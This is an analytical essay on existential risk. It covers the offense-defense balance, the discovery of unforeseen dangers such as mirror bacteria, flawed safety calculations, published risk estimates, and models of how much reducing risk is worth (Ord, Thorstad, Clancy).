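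Skill at exploiting flaws also helps defenders. They can use a model that builds working attacks to confirm that a suspected flaw is real, which saves them from investigating false alarms, and to identify the most urgent flaws. But the jump in attacking ability would probably help only attackers for a time if they obtained the tools before defenders had finished the repairs.

### Vaccines and wider access

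In biology, both protection and access to tools have improved. In January 2020, scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19, and regulators in several countries had authorised vaccines by the end of that year. The fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years. Testing for known diseases and monitoring for new ones have also become cheaper. Meanwhile, more people have gained access to laboratory equipment and expert knowledge, most of whom use them for medicine and research.

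How much a vaccine helps depends on how fast the outbreak spreads. If infections double every week unchecked, they multiply by about 20,000 in 100 days. A vaccine that takes eleven months would then arrive after most people had caught the disease, and even one that took 100 days would be late. Detecting the outbreak three weeks earlier would let any response begin with an eighth as many infections. Early detection, protective equipment and cleaner indoor air are therefore part of the protection, because they allow time to make and distribute a vaccine.

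Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens for later work, but their conditions suggest why the outcome is uncertain. Against a known disease, a good vaccine lets defenders close gaps as they appear. The smallpox eradication campaign relied on finding each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it, which stopped the disease even where many others were unprotected. But nobody can prepare vaccines in advance for every possible disease. Clean air and good protective equipment don't require anyone to know which germ is coming, so they come closer to covering every point.

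Another approach is to limit how many people could do serious harm. In his paper on the vulnerable world, Bostrom suggests running background checks on staff in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. He presents these measures as partial protection against a limited set of dangers. They would do little about a state programme, but they are much less drastic than the worldwide surveillance he also considers.

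Nobody has a good measure of whether destructive reach is ahead of protection. COVID-19 severely tested protection against disease, but not protection against people who want to start an outbreak. Deliberate attacks have been too rare for their number to show a trend. As with large wars, a few quiet decades would be likely whether the underlying danger was rising slowly, falling or staying the same.

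### Protection, difficulty and luck

The harm technology could do has grown enormously since 1945, but the harm people suffer has not grown with it. This could be due to luck, good protection, the difficulty of making the worst weapons, or a shortage of people who want to use them. These explanations have different implications for the future, because new technology can make the worst weapons easier to make while leaving good protection in place.

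*A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* gives a reason to expect protection to adjust. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot a president from a distance, but bodyguards could change their methods too, so it would have been a mistake to predict a large rise in assassinations. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance between attack and defence. Both points seem right. If presidents stay alive only because they spend more on guards and appear less often in public, the death rate can stay flat while attack becomes easier. We would need to know how much spending and restriction it takes to keep the harm constant, and whether that amount is rising.

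Records of near misses would help show how much of a clean record is due to protection and how much to luck. Suppose a country's warning system produces 1,000 false alarms. Officers dismiss 900 at the first check, 90 of the remaining 100 at the second, and nine of the last ten at the third, so one reaches the head of government. If that final check is as reliable as the others, only about one false alarm in 10,000 will lead to a launch. Now suppose that in a second country, 500 of 1,000 false alarms reach the head of government, who happens to doubt every one. That country's clean record depends on one person's judgment. An outsider who knew only that neither country had launched missiles could not tell them apart, and governments keep many of the relevant records secret.

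Small wars can provide evidence sooner than large ones because there are more of them. If protection has improved, a smaller share of minor wars should now become major ones. Braumoeller looked for such a change and did not find it. This is evidence against the idea that countries have become better at containing wars once they begin, though they may have become better at avoiding wars. Clauset told the magazine Nautilus that a model which included where wars were fought, who fought them and why might detect a real change with less than another century of data.

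Where possible, comparing protected and unprotected places would be even better. If shelters save lives, similar storms should kill fewer people in districts that have them. In software, researchers could give each new AI model the same budget and programs to search, and count the flaws it finds that earlier tools missed. They could also compare how long users take to install a repair with how long attackers take to exploit the flaw. If attackers are getting faster while users are not, protection is falling behind, even in a year without a major attack.

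It would also help to know how many people have tried to cause mass harm and why they failed. If the police stopped most of them, that suggests protection works. If most gave up because the work was too hard, cheaper and simpler tools could suddenly increase the number of successful attacks even if no more people attempted them. If hardly anyone has tried, the record is evidence about human motives, and protection against a determined attacker remains largely untested.

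## How much of the risk is still unforeseen?

The evidence on unforeseen risk is indirect, because nobody can count near misses from a danger that nobody has thought of. It consists mainly of people's past successes and failures at foreseeing danger, and of a few researchers' numerical estimates of the unforeseen risk.

### The record of foresight

Ord imagines asking the leading scientists of 1930 to list the existential risks of the coming century. They would probably have left out artificial intelligence, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, which together make up about 86% of the risk that Ord now assigns to named causes.

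But the result depends a great deal on the year. By 1970, scientists were seriously discussing artificial intelligence, had demonstrated genetic engineering and had lived with nuclear weapons for 25 years. Some had also begun to take global warming seriously. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that people fifty years ago would also have found it very difficult to predict what we now consider the greatest risks. They would certainly have struggled to rank them, but a well-read scientist could have listed all four of these dangers.

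A list from 1970 would have missed other things.

| Danger | When it arose | When scientists recognised it |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impacts as a cause of mass extinction | Always present | 1980 |
| Damage to the ozone layer | 1930s | 1974 |
| Nuclear winter | After 1945 | 1982–83 |
| Mirror bacteria | Not yet possible | 1992, and in detail in 2024 |

Chlorofluorocarbons are a clear example of an invention that looked harmless but had a hidden danger. Chemists developed them around 1930 as refrigerants that neither burned nor poisoned people. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that these gases could rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. By 1985, when British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, people had been releasing the gases for half a century. The Montreal Protocol to limit them followed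 two years later.

Ord points out that people talked a lot about nuclear weapons ending the world from 1945 onwards, but nobody found a mechanism that really might do it until the idea of nuclear winter almost forty years later. People were worried about the right technology, though their reasons were wrong. Ord doesn't think the early worry was misguided. An incomplete understanding of a danger can be enough to justify trying to prevent it.

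Asteroids have always been dangerous, but scientists confirmed only in 1960 that they make craters. In 1980, Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues proposed that an asteroid killed off the dinosaurs. Astronomers now think they have found all four near-Earth asteroids more than ten kilometres across, and about 95% of the roughly 920 between one and ten kilometres. They estimate how many remain undiscovered from changes in the rate of discovery.

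Ord suggests plotting the dates when existential risks were discovered, as has been done for asteroids, to see whether we are running out of new ones to find. He sees no particular sign that we are. Even a good plot would be hard to interpret, because inventions keep adding new dangers, whereas the number of asteroids hardly changes. A steady rate of discovery could mean that many old dangers remain hidden, or that people are noticing new ones promptly.

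A plot of when dangers were recognised would also give a trivial danger the same weight as a huge one. On Ord's estimates, the dangers recognised since 1970 are mostly small. He puts the risk from asteroids and comets at 1 in 1,000,000, and nuclear winter is only part of the 1 in 1,000 he gives to nuclear war. Nanotechnology may be an exception, but he gives it no separate figure. The record is therefore evidence that lists of dangers stay incomplete for a long time, but not that the missing dangers are usually the biggest.

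### Mirror life

The most serious recent addition is mirror life, meaning hypothetical organisms, such as bacteria, whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life. In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and might spread through the environment because little in nature would keep them in check. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) describes how the warning came about. According to National Academies slides, the report recommends that nobody create mirror bacteria, given current understanding, but that work on mirror-image molecules for medicine continue.

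Some people foresaw the danger of mirror life about thirty years before the 2024 warning, but this did not stop scientists from trying to create it. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) dates the first warnings to 1992. Yet the European Union, the United States and China all funded projects on mirror life, some as recently as 2019. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some of the scientists behind the 2024 warning had worked towards creating mirror life before deciding against it.

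No group appears to be trying to make mirror bacteria now, and experts think it would take another 10 to 30 years. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* also reports that some scientists put it more than ten years away. This gives people far more warning than they had of nuclear winter or ozone loss. But the comparison makes our foresight look better than it is, because the table can't include a danger that is already possible but that nobody has noticed.

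Scientists have responded quickly. The National Academies held a two-day workshop in September 2025. Scientists who advise the UN Secretary-General consider the risks of mirror molecules low but those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" (United Nations University, *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on Mirror Biology*). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gave mirror life as one of its reasons for setting its Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight (SBS, *'Existential threat'*). In November 2026, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror life.

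Proposals for preventing it include a worldwide moratorium on research aimed at creating mirror cells and a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that Gérard Escher, an adviser to the Geneva foundation, argued at a meeting for a few clear, narrow red lines instead of sweeping agreements meant to anticipate every danger.

All this attention doesn't show that the danger is as large as people fear. Participants in the National Academies workshop held a variety of views, and one concluded that significant evidence for judging the threat is lacking. The biochemist David Perrin told BBC Science Focus that the case that mirror bacteria would evade the immune system isn't strong. Some mirror-image protein fragments have provoked strong immune responses in animals, and he expects several common antibiotics to work against mirror bacteria.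 He thinks drug-resistant germs are a greater threat. Researchers can test some of these points without creating mirror bacteria or anything close to them, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is offering grants for such work.

### Alarms that faded

Other alarms have faded after people looked into them. One was that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere or the hydrogen in the oceans, which later physics ruled out. Many of the scientists worried at the time that their calculations had missed something, but nobody is known to have told the president.

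Physicists have also considered whether a particle collider might produce a strangelet, a clump of a hypothetical kind of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. The main reassurance is that the Moon and the stars have survived billions of years of collisions with cosmic rays, many of which have far more energy than any collider can produce.

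In 1986, the engineer Eric Drexler gave the name "grey goo" to self-copying machines that might consume all living things. The Royal Society concluded in 2004 that such machines were too far off to concern regulators. In the same year, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing would not need self-copying machines. Their argument offers limited reassurance, because it means manufacturers would have no reason to build grey goo, but somebody could still try to build it as a weapon, if it is possible at all.

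These cases are too few to give a rate of false alarms, and they are a biased sample because people forget most alarms that come to nothing. But they show that a frightening mechanism can look plausible at first and then turn out to be impossible, extremely unlikely or pointless to build, and this could still happen with mirror life.

### When a reassuring calculation is wrong

Dismissing a danger can also be a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That is really the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

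P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe occurs is then one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. For a catastrophe that would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, the expected number of deaths rises from 6.5 to about 6,500.

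A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Journals retract only about six in 100,000 biomedical papers, but Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many papers with serious errors also escape retraction.

The error may be in the calculation, in the model or in the theory behind it. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones. The model for the Castle Bravo bomb test left out a reaction that turned out to matter. Lord Kelvin wrongly estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the theory of his time didn't include the heat produced by radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about. Careful checking could have caught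 the mistake over units, but Kelvin could not have discovered radioactivity by rechecking his estimate.

An influential analysis for the collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory put the risk from strangelets at less than two in a billion per year of operation. The calculation had about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

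The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the experts' safety analysis ignored the survivor problem. They corrected this flaw with an argument based on when planets form, which put the risk at less than one in a trillion a year and made the experiment look safer.

The formula is difficult to use because, although we can estimate how often scientific arguments are flawed, hardly anyone can say how likely a catastrophe is if a particular argument fails. That chance may be tiny, since a bad proof that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous. Ord and colleagues recommend using several independent arguments for the same conclusion. If two arguments each independently have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

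They also answer the objection that this reasoning would rule out every action, even dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of any way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so dropping one seems no more dangerous than holding on to it. The reasoning matters when there is a specific mechanism for catastrophe and a calculation is the main reason for dismissing it.

Bostrom used the same point in 2013 to argue that most of the risk from an apparently negligible danger may lie in our uncertainty about the analysis. This gives some support to the idea that lists of risks are incomplete, but the omissions probably don't account for most of the danger. If every dismissed danger carries a one in a million chance of catastrophe, it would take more than 33,000 of them to add up to Ord's 1 in 30 estimate for unforeseen risks. If an analysis were ten times as likely to be flawed, and a flaw ten times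 as likely to lead to catastrophe, about 330 would be enough.

### Estimates of the unknown

Very few people have put a number on unforeseen risks. In 2013, Bostrom described estimates of 10 to 20% for total existential risk this century as fairly typical, but most such estimates don't give a separate figure for unknown causes. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* cites Thomas Rowe and Simon Beard's 2018 survey of published estimates, which found only one source that covered unknown risks, a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong.

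In 2020, Ord estimated the risk at 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks from human activity, 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 6 in total. He also gave 1 in 50 to "other" risks from human activity. Michael Aird explains in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* that these are dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. People have already described all of these, so they don't count as unforeseen.

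Pamlin and Armstrong put the risk from "unknown consequences" at 0.1% over a century. They gave 0.01% each to synthetic biology and nanotechnology, 0.005% each to nuclear war and extreme climate change, and much less to pandemics, asteroids and supervolcanoes. For artificial intelligence they gave only a range, from 0 to 10%, because they thought it was the risk people know least about.

| Estimate | Chance from unforeseen causes | Share of all risk | Share of risk without AI |
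|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 3.3% | 18% | 37% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, AI at 0% | 0.1% | 77% | 77% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, AI at 10% | 0.1% | 1% | 77% |

Both of Ord's shares are based on the sum of his separate estimates, about 19%. His rounded overall figure of 1 in 6 is slightly lower, and unforeseen causes make up 20% of it.

On Ord's figures, the claim that most existential risk is unforeseen is false, since unforeseen causes account for well under half of the risk even when AI is excluded. On Pamlin and Armstrong's figures, the claim is true only if the risk from AI is below about 0.07%. Their estimates do support the narrower claim that unknown dangers outweigh all the known ones except AI combined. But their figure for unknown dangers is also about 33 times lower than Ord's. A person can believe that most of the risk is unforeseen because they think the known dangers are very small.

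Ord says that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. If the unforeseen risk is really 1 in 10 and his other estimates hold, its share rises to 39% of the total risk, or 64% of the risk excluding AI. If the risk from AI is also a third of his estimate, unforeseen causes make up 53% of the total. His estimates therefore don't firmly rule out the claim that most existential risk comes from technologies not yet known. Aird is surprised that Ord allows for only a threefold error, and thinks that even the order of magnitude may be uncertain.

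When Wiblin and colleagues asked about his 1 in 30 estimate, Ord said he would not go lower because people have discovered so many of the risks so recently. He admitted that he was less able to defend it against someone who wanted a higher figure.

Surveys provide only indirect evidence. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom polled participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19%. The survey didn't ask about unknown causes, but the medians for the several causes it named add up to about 17%, which leaves little for anything else.

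Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results came out in 2023, also estimated total extinction risk and the risk from particular causes, but there was no separate question about unknown causes. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave a median of 1% for extinction by 2100. They put the risk from AI at 0.38%, from nuclear war at 0.074% and from engineered pathogens at 0.01%, so about half of the total is left over. The experts gave a total of 6%, of which about a quarter is left over.

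These remainders should not be read as estimates of unforeseen risk, because the median for the total need not equal the sum of the medians for each cause, even if every participant's own answers add up. Some participants may also have been thinking of combinations of known dangers, such as a pandemic followed by a war. The remainders do suggest that a low estimate of AI risk tends to leave more room for other risks. A future survey could find out what participants believe by asking them directly about causes not on the list.

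Some philosophers estimate the chance of extinction without considering particular causes. The best-known method, the Doomsday argument, uses the number of people born so far to estimate how many are likely to be born in future. Commenters on *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* pointed out that an extinction estimate of this kind includes unknown dangers, so subtracting the risk from known dangers would leave the risk from unknown ones. But the method is highly disputed, and the remainder would contain the errors in both the total and the estimates for known dangers.

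### Why poorly understood risks may look large

These estimates may all be too high for poorly understood dangers. Ord gives the example of somebody who knows how violent asteroid impacts are but not how rare. That person might think an impact could very plausibly end humanity, until they learned that humanity had already survived for 2,000 centuries. New technologies have no such record that could lower people's first estimates. If people start with exaggerated fears and correct them only as evidence comes in, the newest dangers will look worst.

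Ranking the dangers makes the problem worse. Suppose ten dangers each have a true probability of 1 in 1,000, and each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too low, correct or ten times too high. There is a 98% chance that at least one estimate is ten times too high, so the danger ranked first will almost always be one whose probability has been overestimated as 1 in 100. The total will also be 3.7 times too high on average, because the overestimates add much more than the underestimates take away.

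Nanotechnology may be a real example. In the 2008 survey, the median estimate for nanotechnology weapons was 5%, the same as for AI. Twelve years later, Ord gave 2% to nanotechnology and all his other miscellaneous risks combined. His figure is also a judgment, but he made it more than thirty years after Drexler described the feared machines, which still had not appeared.

Ord rejects starting with a very low probability and demanding proof before raising it. "You should take a realistic stance on everything," he told Wiblin and colleagues. He thinks greater uncertainty often makes an extreme outcome more likely, because it means nobody can rule the outcome out. He concedes that new evidence could change his large, uncertain estimates the most. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and argues that forecasts of extinction from AI are far too unreliable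 to be useful.

*The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* replies that we can learn little from most of human history about a civilization with today's technology, and that the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war more than once. This is a good reply for nuclear weapons, because near misses are evidence of real danger, but it is much weaker for unforeseen risks, which by definition have no known near misses.

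The objection is therefore strong against high estimates of the total risk, but its effect on the unforeseen share depends on which estimates are too high. If all of Ord's estimates are ten times too high, the unforeseen share stays at 18%. If only those for AI and engineered pandemics are ten times too high, it rises to 48%. If only the estimate for unforeseen risks is ten times too high, it falls to about 2%. People who distrust speculative estimates have at least as much reason to distrust the one for dangers that nobody has described as they do the others.

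If work on AI and pandemics cut both risks by nine tenths, the unforeseen share of the total risk would also rise to 48%, even though the world would be much safer.

### Whether the known categories already cover the unknown

Another objection is that few dangers are entirely new, because most fit into existing categories. Wiblin suggested to Ord that AI covers the risks from computers, pandemics those from the life sciences, and nuclear weapons those from physics, and wondered what was left. Koehler jokingly answered "killer philosophy", though Bostrom's urn does contain ideologies as well as machines.

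Mirror bacteria partly support the objection. Ord's table has no separate line for them, but they could go under engineered pandemics. Nuclear winter belongs under nuclear war, and the loss of the ozone layer under environmental damage. If future surprises are like these, Ord may be counting some risks twice, once under a familiar heading and once as unforeseen.

But a danger can fall within a listed category even when people know little about it. A scientist in 1930 could have listed "new weapons" as a risk, and that category would have included the atomic bomb. Readers would have thought of poison gas and bigger bombers, and nobody would have known to monitor uranium. Readers would also have had no reason to give the category as high a probability as it deserved.

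In a note to *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, Dickens says he tried to make a complete list of existential risks but gave up after about a dozen categories, including a worldwide loss of the motivation to have children. He found these categories too vague to explain where the danger would come from or how likely it was, and thought a list with enough detail would probably be too long to manage.

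The unforeseen share of the risk therefore depends on how much detail a person must predict for a risk to count as foreseen. Suppose half of the risk that Ord assigns to AI and engineered pandemics comes from mechanisms that nobody has described. Adding that half to his unforeseen risks brings the unforeseen share to 53%, so most of the risk becomes unforeseen without any change in his estimates. One-half is an assumption, but not an extreme one for technologies that are still developing. If we required enough detail, though, every future catastrophe would count as unforeseen, and the claim that most risk is unforeseen would be trivial.

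A more useful standard is whether precautions against the known danger also work against the new one. People trying to prevent nuclear war were already doing the most important thing to prevent nuclear winter before anyone had thought of it. Masks and clean air might protect people from mirror bacteria, but they would do nothing for crops or wildlife. In the 1930s, nobody who worried about dangerous chemicals would have banned a refrigerant for being too stable to burn or poison anyone, but that stability allowed it to reach the ozone layer.

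## What each view implies for priorities

Preventing a catastrophe is worth more if a long future would follow. If every century is dangerous, as some people expect, a long future is less likely, so each percentage point of risk removed from this century is worth less, contrary to what most people assume.

### The value of one safer century

*Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (Ord 2014) describes a simple model in which reducing existential risk has "large, but not overwhelming" value. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad credits the model to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski and builds his own argument on it.

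Suppose that every century humanity survives has the same value, v, that the chance of extinction is r in every century, and that no other kind of existential catastrophe can happen. The expected value of the future is then

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, the future is worth four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f·r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus V for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. The cut is therefore worth

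f·r × v/r = f·v

Halving this century's existential risk is worth the same whatever the level of risk. If the risk is 20%, halving it adds ten percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries, counting this one. If the risk is 2%, halving it adds one percentage point to the chance of a future worth fifty centuries. Either gain is worth half a century in expectation.

If we compare risk reductions of equal percentage points instead of equal fractions, pessimism about risk makes prevention less valuable. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 50 years when the risk is 0.2%, but only six months when it is 20%.

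In this model, even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one extra century. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad gives the example of cutting the risk by one trillionth. With eight billion people alive, a century contains 800 billion years of life, so a trillionth of it is less than ten months of one person's life. Helping several people out of poverty could easily be worth more.

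But this argument against relying on tiny chances of saving an enormous future doesn't show that the world already spends enough on prevention. Cutting this century's risk by 1% would be worth eight billion years of life, so even if it cost $100 billion, each year of life would cost $12.50.

Thorstad also models cases in which later centuries are more valuable than this one. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half a century when r is 20%, and fifty centuries when r is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries at the higher risk and nearly 50,000 at the lower. Growth therefore raises the value of prevention far more for people who think the risk is low.

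### Why a limited time of perils changes the answer

The result changes if the danger will end. Let r be the risk per century for the next N centuries, and s a much lower risk from then on. Reaching safety is worth S = v(1 − s)/s, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

f·v·[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r·(1 − r)^(N−1)·S

The first part is the value of the dangerous centuries that people might gain, and it is at most f·v. The second part, which usually matters most, is the extra chance of surviving this century multiplied by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of safety.

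The table gives Thorstad's results for a 10% cut in this century's risk when r is 20%, measured in centuries of human life at today's value.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
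| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

He compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of the coming weekend but can expect a long and happy life if they survive. That person should go to great lengths to survive the weekend. If the danger will instead last all year, the person has almost no chance of surviving, and it makes more sense to enjoy the time that is left.

If the dangerous period is finite, higher risk can make prevention more valuable, but only up to a point. When safety is worth a great deal, cutting risk by a given fraction is worth most if the risk per century is about 1/N, where N is the number of centuries the period lasts. Prevention is therefore worth most at a risk of about 50% a century if the period lasts two centuries and about 10% if it lasts ten, and it becomes less valuable as risk rises further.

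Unforeseen risks matter because they may continue after people have dealt with the known ones. Suppose the known risks disappear after this century, but unforeseen ones remain at Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 per century. Surviving this century then gives humanity an expected thirty more centuries, so raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 0.3 of a century. If the unforeseen risk instead falls to 1 in 3,000, the same percentage point is worth thirty centuries. So even for somebody who works only on AI, the value of that work depends heavily on how well later generations handle unforeseen risks.

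If people expect high risk to continue by default, they have the most to gain by trying to end it. A 1% chance of permanently lowering the risk from 20% a century to 0.1% is worth about ten centuries, twenty times as much as halving this century's risk. A permanent 10% cut, from 20% a century to 18%, is worth only five ninths of a century. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today could still be lowering the risk millions of years from now. That doubt is reasonable for any particular institution, but a change such as getting rid of a whole class of weapons might outlast the institutions that achieved it.

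### Known dangers and general protection

Targeted work deals with one danger, such as a hostile AI, while broad work helps against many, including some that nobody has thought of. Ord's estimates of existential risk this century add up to about 19%, and AI accounts for slightly more than half of that. A measure that reduced every danger by the same proportion would therefore prevent as much risk as a measure against AI alone even if it were only about half as effective. To match a measure against engineered pandemics alone, it could be less than a fifth as effective.

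However, few measures help against everything. Monitoring sewage for any genetic sequence that is spreading fast can reveal a germ that nobody expected, but it can't detect a new kind of bomb. A refuge with its own food and filtered air might save some people from a pandemic or a nuclear winter, whatever caused it. It would do little against a permanent dictatorship or an AI that controlled the world. If refuges did nothing about AI but removed 5% of all other risk on Ord's list, they would lower total risk by about 0.45 percentage points, as much as cutting the risk from AI by 4.5%. The 5% is an assumption, and probably a generous one, since some of the other risks are also dystopias.

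Better institutions could help against the widest range of dangers. Bostrom (2019) suggests improving whistleblower systems, and encouraging funding bodies and ethics committees to consider whether research might lower the skill needed for a biological attack. Ethics committees usually look at the safety of laboratory workers, test animals and human volunteers. These changes don't require predicting a particular weapon. But they take years to establish, and a funder could easily spend a lot on them without learning how much risk they removed.

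If most existential risk comes from technologies not yet known, that favours broad work over work on specific known dangers. But the choice should depend on how much risk the next dollar removes. Broad measures may barely reduce the unforeseen risk, while a smaller known danger may be easy to reduce.

### When to work on what, and when to save

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord explains why the best kind of work changes as a danger approaches. People are "nearsighted" about the future, so research done decades ahead may address the wrong danger, or the wrong part of the right one. Others might have done the research anyway, or better tools might later make it easy. Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

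Other work is better done early. The sooner a movement notices that it is training specialists for the wrong problem, the less effort it wastes. People who learn skills sooner can use them for longer. Ord suggests that an early hour spent attracting more people to the work could produce a hundred hours of work later, but he warns that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

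Some research also has to start early because its steps must be done in order. If a solution needs eight steps of two years each, it takes sixteen years, and no amount of money in the final year can make up for missing the first fifteen. Ord is least certain about this reason for starting early, because he doesn't know how far ahead such research needs to begin.

Ord concluded in 2014 that people should concentrate for about a decade on choosing a direction and building up resources, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He had in mind a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. AI has advanced very quickly in the twelve years since. By his reasoning, it is probably time for direct work on AI, but it is still too early for direct work on technologies that nobody has described.

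Early research can also be worthwhile if it shows whether a risk is credible, and Ord makes an exception for such studies. The warning about mirror life is a good example, since it came when the organisms were still at least a decade away.

Money is useful against almost any danger, so saving it avoids committing too soon to work on a particular one. Ord notes that savings earning a real return of a few percent a year would pay for twice as much work after two or three decades. At 3%, $1 million grows to about $2.1 million in 25 years. But suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the money becomes useless, because a catastrophe has happened or because AI has already settled the outcome, good or bad. The money then has a 28% chance of still being useful after 25 years, and the expected useful amount falls to about $580,000.

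Better knowledge could reverse this. If later work is ten times as valuable because people know what to work on, the same savings are equivalent to $5.8 million of work today. Saving therefore makes the most sense for people who expect the main dangers to be distant and still unknown. Those who expect AI to determine the future within ten years should spend most of their money before then.

### Does faster science still pay?

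Somebody who funds science in general can't choose which discoveries will follow. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, the economist Matt Clancy (2024) asks whether faster science is still worth having if it brings dangerous biology sooner. He compares the world as it is with one in which all science stops for a year. The pause delays by a year the start of a period in which many more people could engineer deadly viruses, but it also deprives later generations of a year of discoveries.

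He explains the calculation with the example of a parent who cares about a child and a future grandchild. If science doesn't pause, the child spends one more year in the dangerous period, with an extra chance d of dying. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2d lifetimes. The benefit of science goes to the grandchild, because discoveries take a long time to reach most people.

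Clancy estimates that a year of science raises later incomes by 0.25%, which makes a life about 0.125% better. The year of science also lengthens life by about 0.26%. Together these gains are worth 0.386% of a lifetime. Science and the pause are equally good when 2d equals 0.386%, which means d is about 0.2%.

His full models include the whole population, a delay of 74 years between research and its average effect, and a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends no longer help with forecasting. He takes his estimates of the danger from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Leaving extinction aside, the benefits of faster science no longer outweigh the harms once the dangerous period adds between 0.13 and 0.15 percentage points to the annual chance of dying, depending on how he models health. The lower figure means about ten million extra deaths a year, close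 to the estimate he cites for COVID-19 in 2021.

The table uses his more realistic model of health. The last column includes extinction again and gives the value of the long-run future in years of the present world's total wellbeing.

| Source of the estimate | Extra chance of dying each year | Value of $1 of science, compared with giving $1 to someone earning $50,000 | Value of the future above which a pause is better |
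|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous period | 0 | 69 | – |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 68 | 19,000 years |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | 48 | 95 years |
| Break-even | 0.13% | 0 | – |

The experts expect about eighteen times as many extra deaths as the superforecasters, but even their figure is well below the break-even level. If engineered pandemics could never end civilization, faster science would do more good than harm on either estimate.

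The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less clear. The superforecasters' answers imply an extinction risk of about 1 in 625,000 a year during the dangerous period, and the experts' about 1 in 4,400. Clancy's results imply that a year of science is worth only two or three hundredths of a year of the world's present wellbeing, partly because the benefits arrive so late. A very small added chance of losing a long future can outweigh that benefit. His simpler model of health raises the length of future needed for this to about 91,000 years with the superforecasters' risk and 470 years with the experts'.

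Whether the future is worth that much depends on the same arithmetic as the value of prevention. If the total risk stays at 20% a century, the future is worth about 400 present years. That is probably enough to justify a pause if the experts' estimate is right, but far too little if the superforecasters' is. If the risk stays at 20% for two centuries and then falls permanently to 0.1% a century, the future is worth about 64,000 present years, which could justify a pause even on the superforecasters' estimate. People who expect lasting safety therefore have more reason to worry about a small increase in danger now.

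They may also have more reason to hurry. Clancy's main calculation assumes that a pause delays the start of the danger but not its end. If science also brings the end closer, going faster shortens the time at risk, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner argued for technology in general. Clancy offers some evidence that science does this. US government funding for research on infectious disease grew sharply after the AIDS epidemic began, and again when people feared bioterrorism. After May 2020, about 5% of new scientific papers dealt with COVID-19. The experts' forecasts also imply that the annual chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1% of people will fall by nearly 70% after 2050. But the forecasts don't show how much of that fall would come from science. And if the first such pandemic is bad enough, even a fast response after it begins may be too late.

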